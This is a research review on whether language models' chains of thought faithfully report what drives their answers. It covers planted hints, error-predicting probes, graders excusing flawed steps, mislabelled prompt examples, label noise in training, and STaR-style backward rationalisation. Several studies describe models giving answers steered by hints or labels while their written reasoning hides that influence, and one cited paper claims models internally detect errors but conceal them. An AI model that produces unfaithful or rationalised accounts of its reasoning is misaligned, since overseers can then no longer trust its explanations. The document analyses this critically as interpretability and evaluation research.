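The judge was GPT-4o-mini, an older model that read the question, the options and the full response but not the correct answer. Its score fell from 0.83 on right answers to 0.68 on wrong ones, and the drop varied widely by subject. On wrong answers it scored 0.88 in algebra but only 0.60 to 0.64 in factual questions, logic and biology. Algebra may be easier to judge because a reader can check each step. The test used one judge and one prompt, so it doesn't show how well a newer model would do.

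Agreement between a judge and the annotators is also limited evidence that the judge is right, because both read the same text. If a rationalisation fools both, the judge's "faithful" label is counted as correct.

### Planting a hint

Planting a hint changes the cause of an answer, so readers don't have to guess what the cause was. The earlier algebra example, in which Llama-3.1-8B derived the hinted option without mentioning the hint, came from such a test.

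Angdembay and colleagues collected many such cases from algebra and school word problems. They asked a model again about problems it had got wrong, adding a remark such as "I think the answer is B, but I'm not sure." They kept a chain if the model switched to the hinted answer without referring to the hint. This gave 185 chains from Llama and 70 from Qwen-2.5-7B. They discarded only three chains for mentioning the hint.

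The hint did not necessarily cause every switch, because both models sampled their answers at random. When the researchers asked again without the hint, Llama solved 59% of these problems on a single new attempt. It failed two further attempts on only 47 of the 185 problems. In some of the other cases, the model may have solved the problem by ordinary reasoning the second time, without needing the hint.

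A chain's failure to mention the hint is not conclusive either. According to Angdembay and colleagues' summary, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) found that a hint can affect the answer through the chain even when the chain does not mention it. For instance, a hint might lead the model to try a method that it then actually uses to reach its answer. The chain would omit one cause of the answer but still report steps that helped produce it.

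The step-removal score failed on these chains too, with an AUROC of 0.39 for Llama and 0.25 for Qwen. It again gave the hinted chains higher faithfulness scores than the genuine ones. This result does not rely on the annotators' judgement, but the genuine chains came from problems the models could already solve, which would lower those chains' scores.

The researchers trained a probe on Llama's hidden states to tell hinted chains from genuine ones. All the hints pointed to right answers, but the probe also did better than chance at separating unfaithful from faithful errors in the annotated chains with wrong answers (average AUROC 0.62).

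A comparison probe, trained on chains in which the model was told to justify a given answer, had an average AUROC of 0.43 on the annotated errors. Reasoning written on request may therefore be a poor model of rationalisation that arises without instruction. The hint probe's success is limited evidence, since the same approach failed in Qwen when the hints came from mathematics problems.

### Errors that hidden states predict

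Researchers can also use probes to look for differences that the text does not show. Angdembay and colleagues trained a probe directly on the annotated wrong answers. It reached an AUROC of 0.67 for Llama, but they detected no signal for Qwen. For Llama, averaging the probe's scores with the judge's raised the AUROC from 0.60 for the judge alone to 0.70. Llama's hidden states seem to contain information about the annotators' labels that the judge did not get from the text.

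Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, make the stronger claim that models internally detect their own errors but hide them. They trained probes on chains for 100 competition mathematics problems to predict whether each final answer was wrong. On 200 new problems, the probes' AUROC was 0.96 for Qwen2.5-3B and 0.72–0.85 for the four other models tested this way.

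The text of the chains gave little indication of which answers were wrong. Qwen2.5-3B's average stated confidence was 4.55 out of 5 when it was wrong and 4.87 when it was right. After only the first step of reasoning, a probe predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.59 for a classifier that used the words in that step. The classifier relied on word frequencies and could not follow an argument, so a capable reader might have noticed problems that it missed.

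A signal can predict a model's errors even if the model does not use it to detect them. Suppose a model's hidden states record whether a film review contains a joke, and the model misreads many jokes. A probe could learn to predict errors from whether a joke is present. The model would still have no internal signal that its answer of "positive" is wrong, and its reasoning could be an honest misreading throughout.

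Problem difficulty could mislead a probe in the same way, so Yuan and colleagues compared right and wrong attempts at the same problem. In four models, the wrong attempts had higher error scores on average, which difficulty alone cannot explain. The gap was 0.13–0.69 standard deviations in the paper's table but 0.55–0.83 in its text. Each comparison used only 13 to 24 problems. In a reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, they found no reliable difference across 14 problems.

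They then tried to use the signal to improve answers:

- **Steering:** They subtracted the direction associated with errors from the hidden states. Accuracy changed by between −6 and +4 percentage points.
- **Selection:** They sampled 12 chains per problem from Qwen2.5-3B and chose the one with the lowest error score. This gave 62% accuracy, compared with 75% for the most common answer. At least one chain was right for 88% of the problems.
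- **Retrying:** Asking the model to revise every answer lowered accuracy by three points. Asking it to revise only the answers that were actually wrong raised accuracy by one point.
- **Patching:** They mixed in hidden states from a correct chain. With an equal mix, Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy fell from 65% to zero.

Yuan and colleagues conclude that the signal reflects the quality of the reasoning but does not control it. The patching result supports this only weakly, because the intervention made the output incoherent and may have destroyed much else. The selection result is more informative. The probe is excellent at predicting which problems a model will fail but poor at choosing among attempts at the same problem, so it may be detecting difficulty more than mistakes.

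The researchers also call a chain unfaithful if the model reports high confidence while the probe predicts an error, as happened in 65% of wrong chains. This definition differs from the one used for rationalisation. A model that honestly misreads a joke could report high confidence while its hidden states contain features that predict failure.

Angdembay and colleagues directly tested whether their signal affected answers. When they pushed Llama's hidden states in the direction associated with unfaithful errors, 22% of answers changed, compared with 8% when they pushed in a random direction. They describe this causal evidence as weak because the test used only 51 chains and a very strong push.

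### Excusing bad steps when the answer fits

Tests in which models grade solutions give better evidence that an answer can shape the reasoning about it. In *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026) took correct solutions to mathematics problems and damaged the reasoning without changing the answer. They removed a premise from the question, shuffled the steps, deleted an essential step, or replaced the argument with a circular one.

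Nine reasoning models then graded the solutions from 0 to 3, where 3 meant no flaws. Every model could solve at least 94.7% of the original problems, yet OpenAI's o1 detected a flaw in only 25% of the damaged solutions and GPT-5 in 52%. The best model, Claude Fable 5, detected one in 83%. When both the reasoning and the answer were wrong, every model detected a flaw in at least 97% of solutions.

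In a separate test on easier problems, 195 people solved 81% of the problems and noticed 75% of the damaged solutions. Their accuracy was close to chance on solutions with a deleted step, so some of the flaws may be matters of judgement.

To see how the grading models went wrong, Sun and colleagues had another language model classify the graders' reasoning. The graders often solved the problem themselves and compared answers. Some then missed the flaw, while others noticed something odd and invented a justification for it. Human reviewers agreed with the classifications for 74 of 100 reasoning chains.

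These classifications are hard to make. For example, one problem states that Jeff has 60 vehicles and twice as many cars as trucks. The damaged solution cites an invented "Principle of Quantifiable Equilibrium" and concludes that he has 20 trucks. GPT-6 Astra gave it full marks and credited it with the equation *t* + 2*t* = 60. The classifier called this a forced rationalisation because the solution contains no such equation. But the solution does mention that 20, when doubled to give the cars, completes the set of 60, so Astra's reading was generous but not entirely made up.

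Sun and colleagues also tested whether the answer affected the verdict by changing it inside four open models. They chose damaged solutions that a model had accepted and replaced its hidden states for the correct answer with those for the next whole number up. The steps stayed the same, but the verdict changed in 52–86% of cases. In their written reasoning, the models also made fewer excuses for bad steps and raised more objections to them.

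Some of that change is reasonable, since a wrong answer is good evidence of a mistake somewhere. But the steps were just as flawed before the answer changed, and the models had accepted them. So the models' written judgement of the steps depended partly on whether the answer fitted.

This is the closest experimental evidence for why a model defends an error, although the answers in the experiment were right and the solutions came from someone else. A model checking its own confident mistake would also see the answer it expects, so it might excuse weak steps for the same reason. Sun and colleagues did not test this.

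### Whether confident errors are the rationalised ones

Angdembay and colleagues did not sort wrong answers by how confident the model was before it began its chain of reasoning, so their counts cannot show whether rationalisation is more common among confident errors than hesitant ones.

Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026), in *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, did examine uncertainty. They compared what each answer logically needs from the chain with what the model's prediction actually depends on. Their measure counts dependence on steps outside the answer's logical support:

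unfaithful dependence = *I*(answer; other steps | question, supporting steps)

Here *I* is mutual information, which measures how much the other steps help predict the answer once the question and the supporting steps are known. On mathematics and multi-step factual questions, unfaithfulness was associated with greater uncertainty, but only weakly or inconsistently with whether the answer was right. Wan and colleagues had also found more unfaithfulness when their model was less confident.

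Neither result rules out confident rationalisation. Wan and colleagues' measure misses it whenever the chain and the answer agree. The measure of unfaithful dependence can also miss it, because if the question alone fixed the answer before the chain began, no step could help predict the answer, and the unfaithful dependence would be zero.

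## Wrong labels in the prompt

Wrong labels in a prompt can also determine the model's answer, but less directly than a hint does, because they belong to other items and the model has to generalise from them.

### Slips and reversals

In-context learning is learning from solved examples in a prompt. It doesn't change the model's weights, so a wrong label in the prompt affects only the model's response to that prompt, unlike a wrong label in the training data.

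The model learns in training to associate a phrase like "a joy from start to finish" with "positive". If the prompt labels that phrase negative, the model could treat the label as a mistake and ignore it, or take it as a sign that the prompt uses the labels in an unusual way. Only the pattern across many examples can show which interpretation is right.

If most labels are right and the wrong ones are random, the model does best to ignore the wrong ones. If every label is reversed, the examples define a new task in which the expected answer for a positive review is "negative". A researcher who scores that answer by its ordinary meaning will mark it wrong, although the model did what the examples showed.

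Suppose a reader considers only two possibilities, that the labels have their usual meanings or that someone has swapped them, and expects a share *m* of slips either way. After seeing *f* flipped labels and *r* right ones, the reader should update as follows:

odds of a swap = prior odds × ((1 − *m*) / *m*)^(*f* − *r*)

If 10% of labels are slips, each flipped label multiplies the odds that the meanings have been swapped by 9, and each right label divides them by 9. If 16 of 32 labels are flipped, the evidence cancels out and the reader should keep the usual meanings. If 20 are flipped, the odds rise by a factor of about 43 million, enough to convince a reader who initially thought a swap a million times less likely than ordinary labelling. A rational reader should therefore ignore wrong labels until about half are flipped, then switch abruptly to the swapped meanings.

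*Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (Krishna Kumar, 2025) summarises two earlier results that show why it matters whether labels are random or reversed. Min and colleagues (2022) found that randomly permuting the labels in a prompt reduced models' accuracy only slightly. Wei and colleagues (2023) reversed the labels and found that very large models could adopt the new meanings but smaller ones could not.

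### DeepSeek-R1 with mislabelled reviews

The DeepSeek-R1 test in *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* covered the range between clean and fully reversed labels. The researchers used SST-2, a set of short extracts from film reviews. For each of 100 test extracts, they drew 16 new examples of each label, flipped a set share of the labels, and scored the model's answer against the original label:

| Labels flipped | Accuracy | Average chain length |
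|---|---|---|
| 0% | 98% | 407 tokens |
| 25% | 94% | 769 tokens |
| 50% | 74% | 1,542 tokens |
| 75% | 30% | 2,412 tokens |
| 100% | 6% | 1,184 tokens |

The model switched more gradually than the rational reader would. With half the labels flipped, the examples gave no reason to prefer the reversed meanings, yet accuracy fell by 24 points. With three-quarters flipped, the evidence for a noisy reversal was overwhelming, but 30% of the answers still matched the original labels. Both figures have a margin of error of about nine points.

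The result with 50% of the labels wrong is the clearest sign of harm from noise, because those examples did not define a new task. With all of the labels wrong, most of the "errors" came from a model that had learned the reversed task. A study that scored those answers against the true labels would find dozens of apparent mistakes that the model defended, even though it may have understood every one of those reviews correctly.

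The researchers did not record the answers the model would have given before reasoning, or its confidence in them. The table therefore can't show whether the chains moved the model towards the flipped labels or away from them.

### What the longer chains contain

Chains were longest when 75% of the labels were flipped, nearly six times as long as with clean labels. The researchers suggest that the labels' usual meanings conflicted with the examples, and that the remaining correct labels kept the model from settling on a simple reversal. The extra text could mean that the model was comparing the evidence, or only that it had not resolved the conflict.

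One chain from the 75% condition shows both revision and rationalisation. The model considered that the labels might be reversed, but dropped the idea because some examples contradicted it, even though a reversal would have fitted about three-quarters of the labels. It then counted letters and guessed that a text was positive if it contained an even number of e's. It noted that this rule did not fit every example either, but kept it for lack of a better one.

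The model tested hypotheses against evidence, though not well. It also invented the rule about e's to explain labels that were not based on it. This comes close to rationalising the labels, but the model seems to have used the rule to choose its answer rather than to defend one it already had.

In another chain from the same condition, the model pointed out that the prompt had labelled praise for a director's visual style as negative, and suggested that some labels might have been flipped. It then labelled the new extract positive as "the most logical output". This matched the true label, but the researchers present it as a failure to adapt to the majority of the examples. Whether the model resisted noise or failed to learn the task depends on whether its answer is judged against the true label or the pattern in the prompt.

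When every label was flipped, the model read an extract calling a film an "utter turkey". It worked out that the labels in the prompt were inverted, judged the extract negative, and answered "positive". The answer is wrong by the true label, but the model gave its reason openly in the chain, so this is neither a misreading nor a rationalisation.

A related experiment in the same paper suggests that contradiction alone does not produce long chains. The researchers told DeepSeek-R1 to answer 100 factual questions, each from a supplied passage. When the passage was false, the model gave the false answer 78% of the time, and its responses averaged 219 tokens, compared with 199 for true passages. In one case it wrote that Oslo lies far south of the Arctic Circle, then answered that the Arctic Circle crosses Norway at Oslo because the passage stated it. When the passage was irrelevant, responses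 averaged 1,311 tokens, and most ended in "I don't know".

The instruction to use the passage told the model which source to follow, so it could notice a conflict without reasoning further about it. The film-review prompts contained no instructions. The long chains at 75% may therefore be due more to the unclear task than to careful weighing of the labels.

DeepSeek-V3, a version without reasoning training, also followed the false passages 78% of the time. DeepSeek-R1 could identify a false statement in its chain of reasoning, but it was no less likely to repeat it. Both models had been prompted to rely on the passage, so following it was arguably the right response.

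### Small models and the override rate

Krishna Kumar tested reversed labels on eight open models with 1 to 12 billion parameters. The prompts contained one to eight examples, and the models answered in at most three tokens, with no chain of reasoning. The results therefore show how wrong labels affect the kind of answer a model gives before it reasons. The table covers five of the models on SST-2 with eight examples:

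| Model | Accuracy, correct examples | Accuracy, reversed examples | Followed the reversed labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, base | 91.9% | 37.4% | 62.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, instruction-tuned | 92.5% | 47.4% | 52.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 94.0% | 52.1% | 47.9% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 93.1% | 63.0% | 37.0% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 90.7% | 81.6% | 18.4% |

Reversed examples had a large effect on most of these models, but none of them adopted the reversal consistently. Krishna Kumar makes a stronger claim, that models of this size cannot override the meanings of labels. The main support for it is the semantic override rate, which was exactly zero in every test:

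semantic override rate = *P*(answer = true label and answer = reversed label)

This rate has to be zero because reversal changes every label, so no answer can match both the true label and the reversed one. A model that learned the reversal perfectly would also score zero, and so would DeepSeek-R1 on the fully reversed reviews. The rate therefore doesn't measure whether models can change what a label means.

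The share of answers that follow the reversed labels is more informative, especially on tasks with more than two labels. Krishna Kumar replaced each of four news topic labels with the next one in a cycle. The instruction-tuned Llama model then gave the true topic 43.9% of the time and the replacement topic 20.8% of the time. About 35% of answers matched neither. On this task, the examples confused the model but did not teach it the new rule.

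The model might have learned the reversal with more examples. Its accuracy on SST-2 fell from 86.6% with one reversed example to 47.4% with eight, and was still falling steeply. The prompts also included an instruction to classify each review's sentiment, which contradicted the reversed examples. DeepSeek-R1 had 32 examples and no such instruction, and it is a much larger model that reasons before answering. Any of these differences could explain why it learned the reversal, so the contrast isn't evidence that reasoning was the cause.

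### Judges shown false labels

Detecting rationalisation requires the model's explanations as well as its answers. In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) collected both from five small open models that judged which of two summaries of a document was better. Labels in the prompt gave each summary's supposed source, either a language model or an older method that extracts sentences from the document.

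In most of the tests, a single language model had written both summaries as paraphrases of each other, so the labels gave no good reason to prefer either. Two people who each compared 100 of the pairs called 94 and 92 of them ties. The judges saw the pairs with no labels, "true" labels, swapped labels, or placebo labels that carried no relevant information. They gave a verdict, followed by a short explanation. The table shows how often they preferred summary 1, which the "true" labels attributed to a language model:

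| Judge | No labels | "True" labels | Swapped labels | Placebo labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 54% | 100% | 80% | 96% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 47% | 86% | 76% | 68% |
| Mistral-7B | 55% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 46% | 75% | 75% | 23% |
| Zephyr-7B | 51% | 100% | 100% | 92% |

Each figure comes from 1,000 verdicts, so these shifts are too large to be due to chance. The summaries did not change, so the labels caused the shifts. Placebo labels often had nearly as much effect as the "true" ones, and moved Qwen2.5-7B in the opposite direction, so the judges were not simply favouring language models.

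The results for swapped labels are hard to interpret because the paper's main text and appendix contradict each other. Swapped labels favour summary 2 under the definition in the methods section, so the judges went against them. The main text accordingly reports that false labels barely swayed the judges, but the appendix says the same verdicts followed the false labels.

A further test fits the appendix better. Tapwal and colleagues revealed the true labels after the judges had given verdicts with swapped ones, and the judges then changed 76–85% of their verdicts. If the judges had ignored the swapped labels, revealing the true ones should have changed few verdicts. But Li and colleagues found that models sometimes change an answer merely because someone questions it, and this test had no comparison in which the judges reconsidered without new labels.

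Tapwal and colleagues also examined explanations in cases where the label did not change the verdict. They measured how much each explanation differed in meaning from the one the judge wrote without labels, on a scale where 0 means identical, 0.5 unrelated and 1 opposite. The average was 0.75–0.81, which is implausibly high for two explanations of the same verdict on the same summaries. The same measure gave 0.08–0.28 in tests where the researchers padded one summary or made its tone more assertive.

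The researchers also scored whether each explanation was closer in meaning to a description of the source the label favoured or to a description of the other source. A score of 0.5 would be neutral. Mistral-7B scored highest, at about 0.43, Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.25–0.35, and the other three scored 0.10 or less. The researchers read the higher scores as a sign that explanations shift towards the label, but even those scores are below 0.5. A rise from the score of the unlabelled explanations would be better evidence, but the measure does not capture such a rise.

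The study therefore gives strong evidence that labels can determine a verdict, but weak evidence that they change the explanation when the verdict stays the same. When a label determines the verdict, an explanation that cites only the summary's accuracy or fluency is a rationalisation as defined here. Tapwal and colleagues do not report how many explanations were rationalisations of this kind and how many cited the label.

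The labels still influenced the judges when they were asked to assess accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency before deciding. Without labels, they called 71–84% of the pairs ties. With "true" labels, they called 8–22% ties and chose the summary attributed to a language model 66–92% of the time. The labels evidently influenced the judges as much when they reasoned before the verdict as when they explained it afterwards.

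A stricter procedure worked much better. The judges first wrote notes with supporting quotations. They could not revise these notes, and they scored the summaries from them alone. Ties stayed above 82% with or without the "true" labels. But nearly all of these pairs were of equal quality, so the test can't show whether judges using this procedure would still notice a real difference.

### Wrong steps beside right answers

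A worked example can also contain faulty reasoning and still end in the right answer. *Can Language Models Perform Robust Reasoning in Chain-of-thought Prompting with Noisy Rationales?* (Zhou, Tao and colleagues, 2024) introduced a dataset called NoRa to test how models handle such examples. The paper's main model was GPT-3.5, which is long superseded.

One task was addition in base 9, where the digits run from 0 to 8. The prompt contained three worked solutions with eight correct steps each. The researchers inserted extra steps that were either irrelevant, such as a list of the world's oceans, or wrong, such as a sum done in base 10. The other steps and the final answer stayed correct. Accuracy on new problems was 46.4% with clean solutions and 7.2% with no examples at all:

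| Extra steps per solution | Accuracy, irrelevant steps | Accuracy, wrong steps |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 39.3% | 23.2% |
| 4 | 30.3% | 10.1% |
| 6 | 26.6% | 6.0% |

With six wrong steps per solution, the model did no better than without examples. The effect was smaller on other tasks. On questions about family relationships, the same proportion of wrong steps lowered accuracy from 45.7% to 28.3%.

Wrong answers lowered accuracy less than wrong steps did. When Zhou and colleagues shuffled the answers among the three base-9 examples but left the reasoning intact, accuracy fell only to 35.7%. But the worked solutions in this task also stated the right answer in their last line, so the prompt may still have contained it. Garcia's results show how much a model can rely on such a line.

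Telling the model to review its own answers helped little. It raised accuracy from 6.0% to 12.3% in the noisiest condition but lowered it from 46.4% to 24.3% when the examples were clean. Adding one clean example helped far more. Zhou and colleagues had the model use that example as a guide to rewrite each noisy solution, kept the rewrites that still reached the recorded answer, and took a vote among several new attempts at the problem. This raised accuracy to 48–59% when the original examples contained wrong steps.

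That method removes noise from the reasoning, but it depends on the recorded answers being right. If one were wrong, the filter would discard every sound rewrite and keep only those that reach the wrong answer, so the method could fill the prompt with rationalisations.

Even correct worked examples can make more recent models less accurate. In *From Harm to Help*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025) gave five open reasoning models high-quality solutions that DeepSeek-R1 had written for similar problems. On the AIME 2025 competition problems, one example lowered accuracy by roughly 6–16% compared with no examples, and three lowered it by up to 35%.

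The researchers attribute this to copying from similar-looking examples and to trouble applying an example's method to a different problem. In one case, the example listed pairs of neighbours to show which combinations its rule forbade. The new problem was about choosing chairs so that no chosen chair had chosen chairs on both sides, which rules out three in a row. The model instead ruled out choosing any two adjacent chairs, which was stricter than the problem required.

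Wang and colleagues did not test examples with wrong steps or wrong labels, but their result affects how researchers should test these in reasoning models. If accuracy is lower than with a prompt without examples, the drop could come from including any examples at all, even correct ones. The proper comparison is therefore with the same examples correctly solved and labelled.

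## Wrong labels in supervised training

Unlike a wrong label in a prompt, a wrong label in training data can affect a model's answers long after training ends, because supervised training adjusts the model's weights to lower this loss:

loss = −log *P*(recorded text, given the question)

The recorded text may be just an answer, or a chain of reasoning followed by an answer. When the label is wrong, a chain that supports it teaches the model an argument for the wrong answer as well as the answer itself.

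### Wrong answers without reasoning

Random label noise should lower a model's confidence before it lowers its accuracy. Suppose 20% of film reviews have flipped labels and nothing in the text shows which. A model that learns only general patterns gets the lowest average loss by giving the true label a probability of 0.8. It still answers correctly, but less confidently than after clean training. A model that also memorises individual reviews can lower the loss further by giving each wrong label a probability near 1, which makes it confidently wrong about those reviews.

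*Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) reports how accuracy changes in practice. The researchers fine-tuned three older models on sentiment classification, question answering and translation from English to French. They corrupted 20%, 30% or 40% of the training examples and tested every model on clean data. For sentiment they flipped the label, and for the other tasks they substituted an unrelated answer or translation. Higher scores are better on all three measures:

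| Task | Model | Clean | 20% wrong | 30% wrong | 40% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment (accuracy) | GPT-2 | 91.3 | 90.7 | 88.8 | 75.5 |
| | Qwen2-0.5B | 94.4 | 90.7 | 81.6 | 57.7 |
| | Llama-2-7B | 94.1 | 91.6 | 95.1 | 85.1 |
| Questions (word overlap, F1) | GPT-2 | 35.5 | 33.7 | 32.6 | 31.6 |
| | Qwen2-0.5B | 68.0 | 60.9 | 51.9 | 49.7 |
| | Llama-2-7B | 85.7 | 79.0 | 52.2 | 73.9 |
| Translation (phrase overlap, BLEU) | GPT-2 | 5.1 | 3.8 | 2.5 | 1.8 |
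| | Qwen2-0.5B | 44.8 | 43.5 | 42.4 | 42.7 |
| | Llama-2-7B | 52.0 | 51.9 | 50.0 | 50.4 |

At 40% noise, scores were on average 21% lower than with clean labels. Qwen2's sentiment accuracy dropped below the 70% it had before any fine-tuning, even though most of its training labels were right. Llama-2's scores did not fall steadily as noise rose. Its sentiment accuracy was higher with 30% wrong labels than with none, and its question-answering score fell to 52.2 and then recovered to 73.9. Differences between training runs probably account for some of this, so individual scores deserve little weight.

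The researchers also tried adding typing and grammatical errors to the input text. Scores stayed within three points of clean training in all but one case, where GPT-2 improved by 8.5 points, which looks like an outlier. The comparison somewhat exaggerates how much worse wrong labels are than input errors, because a corrupted input had errors in only about 10–15% of its words, whereas a corrupted label was entirely wrong.

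None of these models wrote chains of reasoning, and the researchers did not measure confidence. The results show that wrong labels can produce more errors on new items, but they do not show whether a model would defend those errors if it reasoned before answering.

### Computing one answer and giving another

In *Reason to Rote*, Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) trained small language models from scratch on two tasks with 5% label noise, then looked inside the models that had memorised the wrong labels.

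One task was adding two four-digit numbers. When a sum was mislabelled, every digit of the label was wrong, so correct addition could not produce any part of it. The other task used invented facts about people, such as that Drew is Adam's mentor and Drew has a crush on Helen. To answer "Who is the crush of the mentor of Adam?", the model must first identify Drew and then Helen. Wrong labels for these questions named another person at random.

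The addition model learned to add before it memorised the wrong labels in its training data, such as 7143 for 3012 + 2473. By step 4,000, it answered nearly all the mislabelled sums correctly, although it had never seen their true answers. After about step 5,000, it began to give the wrong labels instead. By the end of training, it reproduced almost every label in the training set, right or wrong, and still answered almost all new sums correctly. The two-hop model followed a similar course.

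Du and colleagues then checked whether the finished models still computed the true answers to mislabelled items. In the addition model, they applied the final output stage to earlier layers to see what first digit the model would give for each mislabelled sum if it stopped there. At layer 2, the model favoured the true digit about 50% of the time and the memorised one about 10%. At layer 3, these figures were about 0% and 100%. In the two-hop model, a probe on layer 5 could identify the true answer for more than 30% of mislabelled questions, compared with 5% by guessing.

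The correct computation might have been a leftover that played no part in the wrong answer, so the researchers intervened on it:

- **Removing the intermediate person:** To answer "Who is the crush of the mentor of Adam?" with a memorised name, a model has no need to work out that the mentor is Drew. The researchers erased the part of the hidden states from which a probe could identify the intermediate person. This made the model substantially less likely to give its memorised wrong answers, especially when they did it at layer 2. It damaged correct answers to new questions even more.
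- **Disabling attention heads:** Attention heads are the components that move information between positions in the text. Disabling those that carried the two-hop reasoning badly damaged answers to new questions but did milder damage to memorised ones. The memorised answers seemed to draw on many scattered cues, so losing one was less serious.
- **Restoring earlier activity:** The researchers replaced the activity of neurons in the higher layers of the addition model with their activity from before memorisation. The model largely lost the wrong labels but kept its ability to add. For 3536 + 4028, whose recorded answer was 6108, the most influential neuron had dropped from 2.07 to 0.18 during memorisation, while its response to most other sums had barely changed.

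The models therefore worked towards the true answer and then adjusted the result for the items they had memorised, rather than storing the wrong labels in a separate table.

This resembles rationalisation in that something other than sound reasoning determines the final answer. But these models wrote no steps, so the experiment shows a gap between computation and answer, but doesn't show how a model would justify that answer in words. A model that had memorised the film review as "positive" might read the joke correctly in its chain and still answer "positive", reinterpret the joke to fit the label, or follow its chain and reject the label.

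The closest evidence on that point is a letter-counting experiment by Dang and colleagues. In its chains of reasoning, a reasoning model usually overruled the wrong counts it had learned in training, but letter counts are easy to check.

### A rule that survives 80% noise

At 5% noise, memorising the wrong labels hardly affected answers to new sums. Liu and Lu (2026), in *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, tested much higher noise rates on modular arithmetic, where totals wrap around as on a clock. With 113 numbers on the clock, 100 + 50 gives 37. They used networks with only two layers, not language models.

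When 80% of the training labels were wrong, a network still learned the rule for the sums, but the wrong labels it had memorised made its answers to new sums unreliable. Networks that solve this task represent numbers as waves, and each neuron tends to have one dominant frequency. Liu and Lu kept only that frequency in every neuron, and the filtered network answered nearly all new sums correctly. The discarded frequencies could still reproduce many of the wrong labels but were of little use on new sums.

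Even with 80% of labels wrong, the true answer was 28 times as common as any particular wrong one, because the wrong labels were spread over 112 other numbers. With only two labels, 80% noise would teach the reversed task. The filter also depends on knowing in advance that the solution consists of waves, and nobody has a comparable filter for the meaning of a joke. A more general method, which sorted whole neurons into those that carried the rule and those that carried the noise, helped less because most neurons carried some of both.

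Liu and Lu also report that networks too small to memorise the noise often gave the true answer even for mislabelled sums, but assigned it a lower probability, reflecting the share of correct labels. Larger networks memorised the noise and were more confident in the right answers to new sums. Label noise can therefore lower or raise confidence, depending on whether the model is large enough to memorise the noise.

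The two studies found different things about what a model learns first. Du and colleagues' models learned the rule before the wrong labels, which suggests stopping training early to avoid memorisation. Liu and Lu's networks fitted the wrong labels slightly faster than the right ones at the start, so early stopping may not be dependable. Liu and Lu attribute their result to training on the whole dataset at every step, which can give mislabelled items more influence than the others.

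### Reasoning written backwards from the answer

Many datasets contain questions and answers but no reasoning, and writing it by hand is expensive. Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, introduced an influential way for a model to write its own. STaR stands for Self-Taught Reasoner, and it repeats these steps:

1. The model writes a chain and an answer for each question.
2. A program keeps the chains whose answers match the recorded labels.
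3. For each question the model got wrong, it sees the recorded label as a hint and writes a new chain.
4. The program keeps the new chains that reach the recorded label and deletes the hint from the question.
5. The researchers fine-tune the original model on everything the program kept.

Zelikman and colleagues called the third step "rationalization" and considered it useful because it lets the model learn from problems it cannot yet solve. They tested it on GPT-J, an early open model with 6 billion parameters. On CommonsenseQA, accuracy was 60.0% after training on answers alone, 68.8% with STaR but no hints, and 72.5% with STaR and hints. On school word problems, hints made little difference (10.7% with hints, 10.1% without).

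Suppose the dataset wrongly labels the example film review as positive. In step 1, the model interprets the joke correctly and answers "negative", but the program discards this sound chain because its answer does not match the label. In step 3, the model receives the hint "positive" and writes that the stock phrase expresses mild approval and that the joke is friendly. The program keeps this chain and deletes the hint, so the training set now contains a rationalisation that looks like ordinary reasoning from the review to its label.

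A more accurate model makes this happen more often. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 items with two possible labels, and 100 of the labels are wrong. Assume that the model's errors are independent of the label errors and that a hint always produces a matching chain:

| Model's accuracy | Wrong labels reached without a hint | Wrong labels reached with a hint | Right labels reached with a hint |
|---|---|---|---|
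| 60% | 40 | 60 | 360 |
| 80% | 20 | 80 | 180 |
| 95% | 5 | 95 | 45 |

At 60% accuracy, 40 of the 100 chains for wrong labels are the model's own misreadings, and 60 of the 420 hinted chains support a wrong label. At 95% accuracy, only 5 of the 100 are misreadings, and two-thirds of the hinted chains support a wrong label. Skipping the hints would remove most of these rationalisations, but the model would lose the hard questions the hints were meant to keep in training.

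Real hinted chains do not always fit their answers. In one of Zelikman and colleagues' examples, a man buys coffee while waiting for his wife to arrive from France, and the question asks where he might be. The recorded answer is "train station", although "airport" is also an option, and the researchers call the question ambiguous. The model's chain began with the reason that people wait for flights at airports but ended with "train station" as the answer. The model had seen hints during training and had apparently learned that the hinted answer was always right. The program checks only the answer, so it would keep this chain.

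A model shown a wrong label may also write that the label is wrong, as seems to have happened in the rare-disease study described earlier. Backward generation from one wrong label can therefore produce a fluent defence of it, a contradiction or an explicit objection, and training on each would teach a different habit.

Even a smooth defence of a wrong label does not necessarily teach the next model to rationalise, because that model is never shown the hint. It may learn that such jokes are friendly and use that false premise to reach "positive". By the definition used here, its error would be honest, because correcting the premise would change the answer. Or it may learn to settle on an answer first and find reasons afterwards. The training text is the same in both cases, so only tests on the trained model could show which it learned.

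### How much a chain depends on a visible answer

*Measuring and Mitigating Post-hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation* offers three measures of "anchoring", its term for the influence of a visible answer on a chain of reasoning.

Lexical anchoring is the share of the answer's distinctive words that appear in the chain. It excludes words already in the question and gives more weight to rare ones.

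Trajectory anchoring measures how much easier the answer makes it to predict the chain. At each token, the researchers compare the model's uncertainty with and without the answer in view:

trajectory anchoring = average over tokens of [*H*(next token | question, chain so far) − *H*(next token | question, answer, chain so far)]

Here *H* is entropy, without the normalisation used earlier. A chain can score high on this measure even if it contains none of the words in the answer.

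Probabilistic anchoring measures how much easier the chain makes it to predict the answer. If ℓ is the average log probability of the answer's tokens, then:

probabilistic anchoring = (ℓ(answer | question, chain) − ℓ(answer | question)) / −ℓ(answer | question)

For example, if adding the chain to the model's input raises ℓ from −2 to −0.5, the score is 1.5/2 = 0.75. Good reasoning also makes its conclusion predictable, so a high score does not prove rationalisation.

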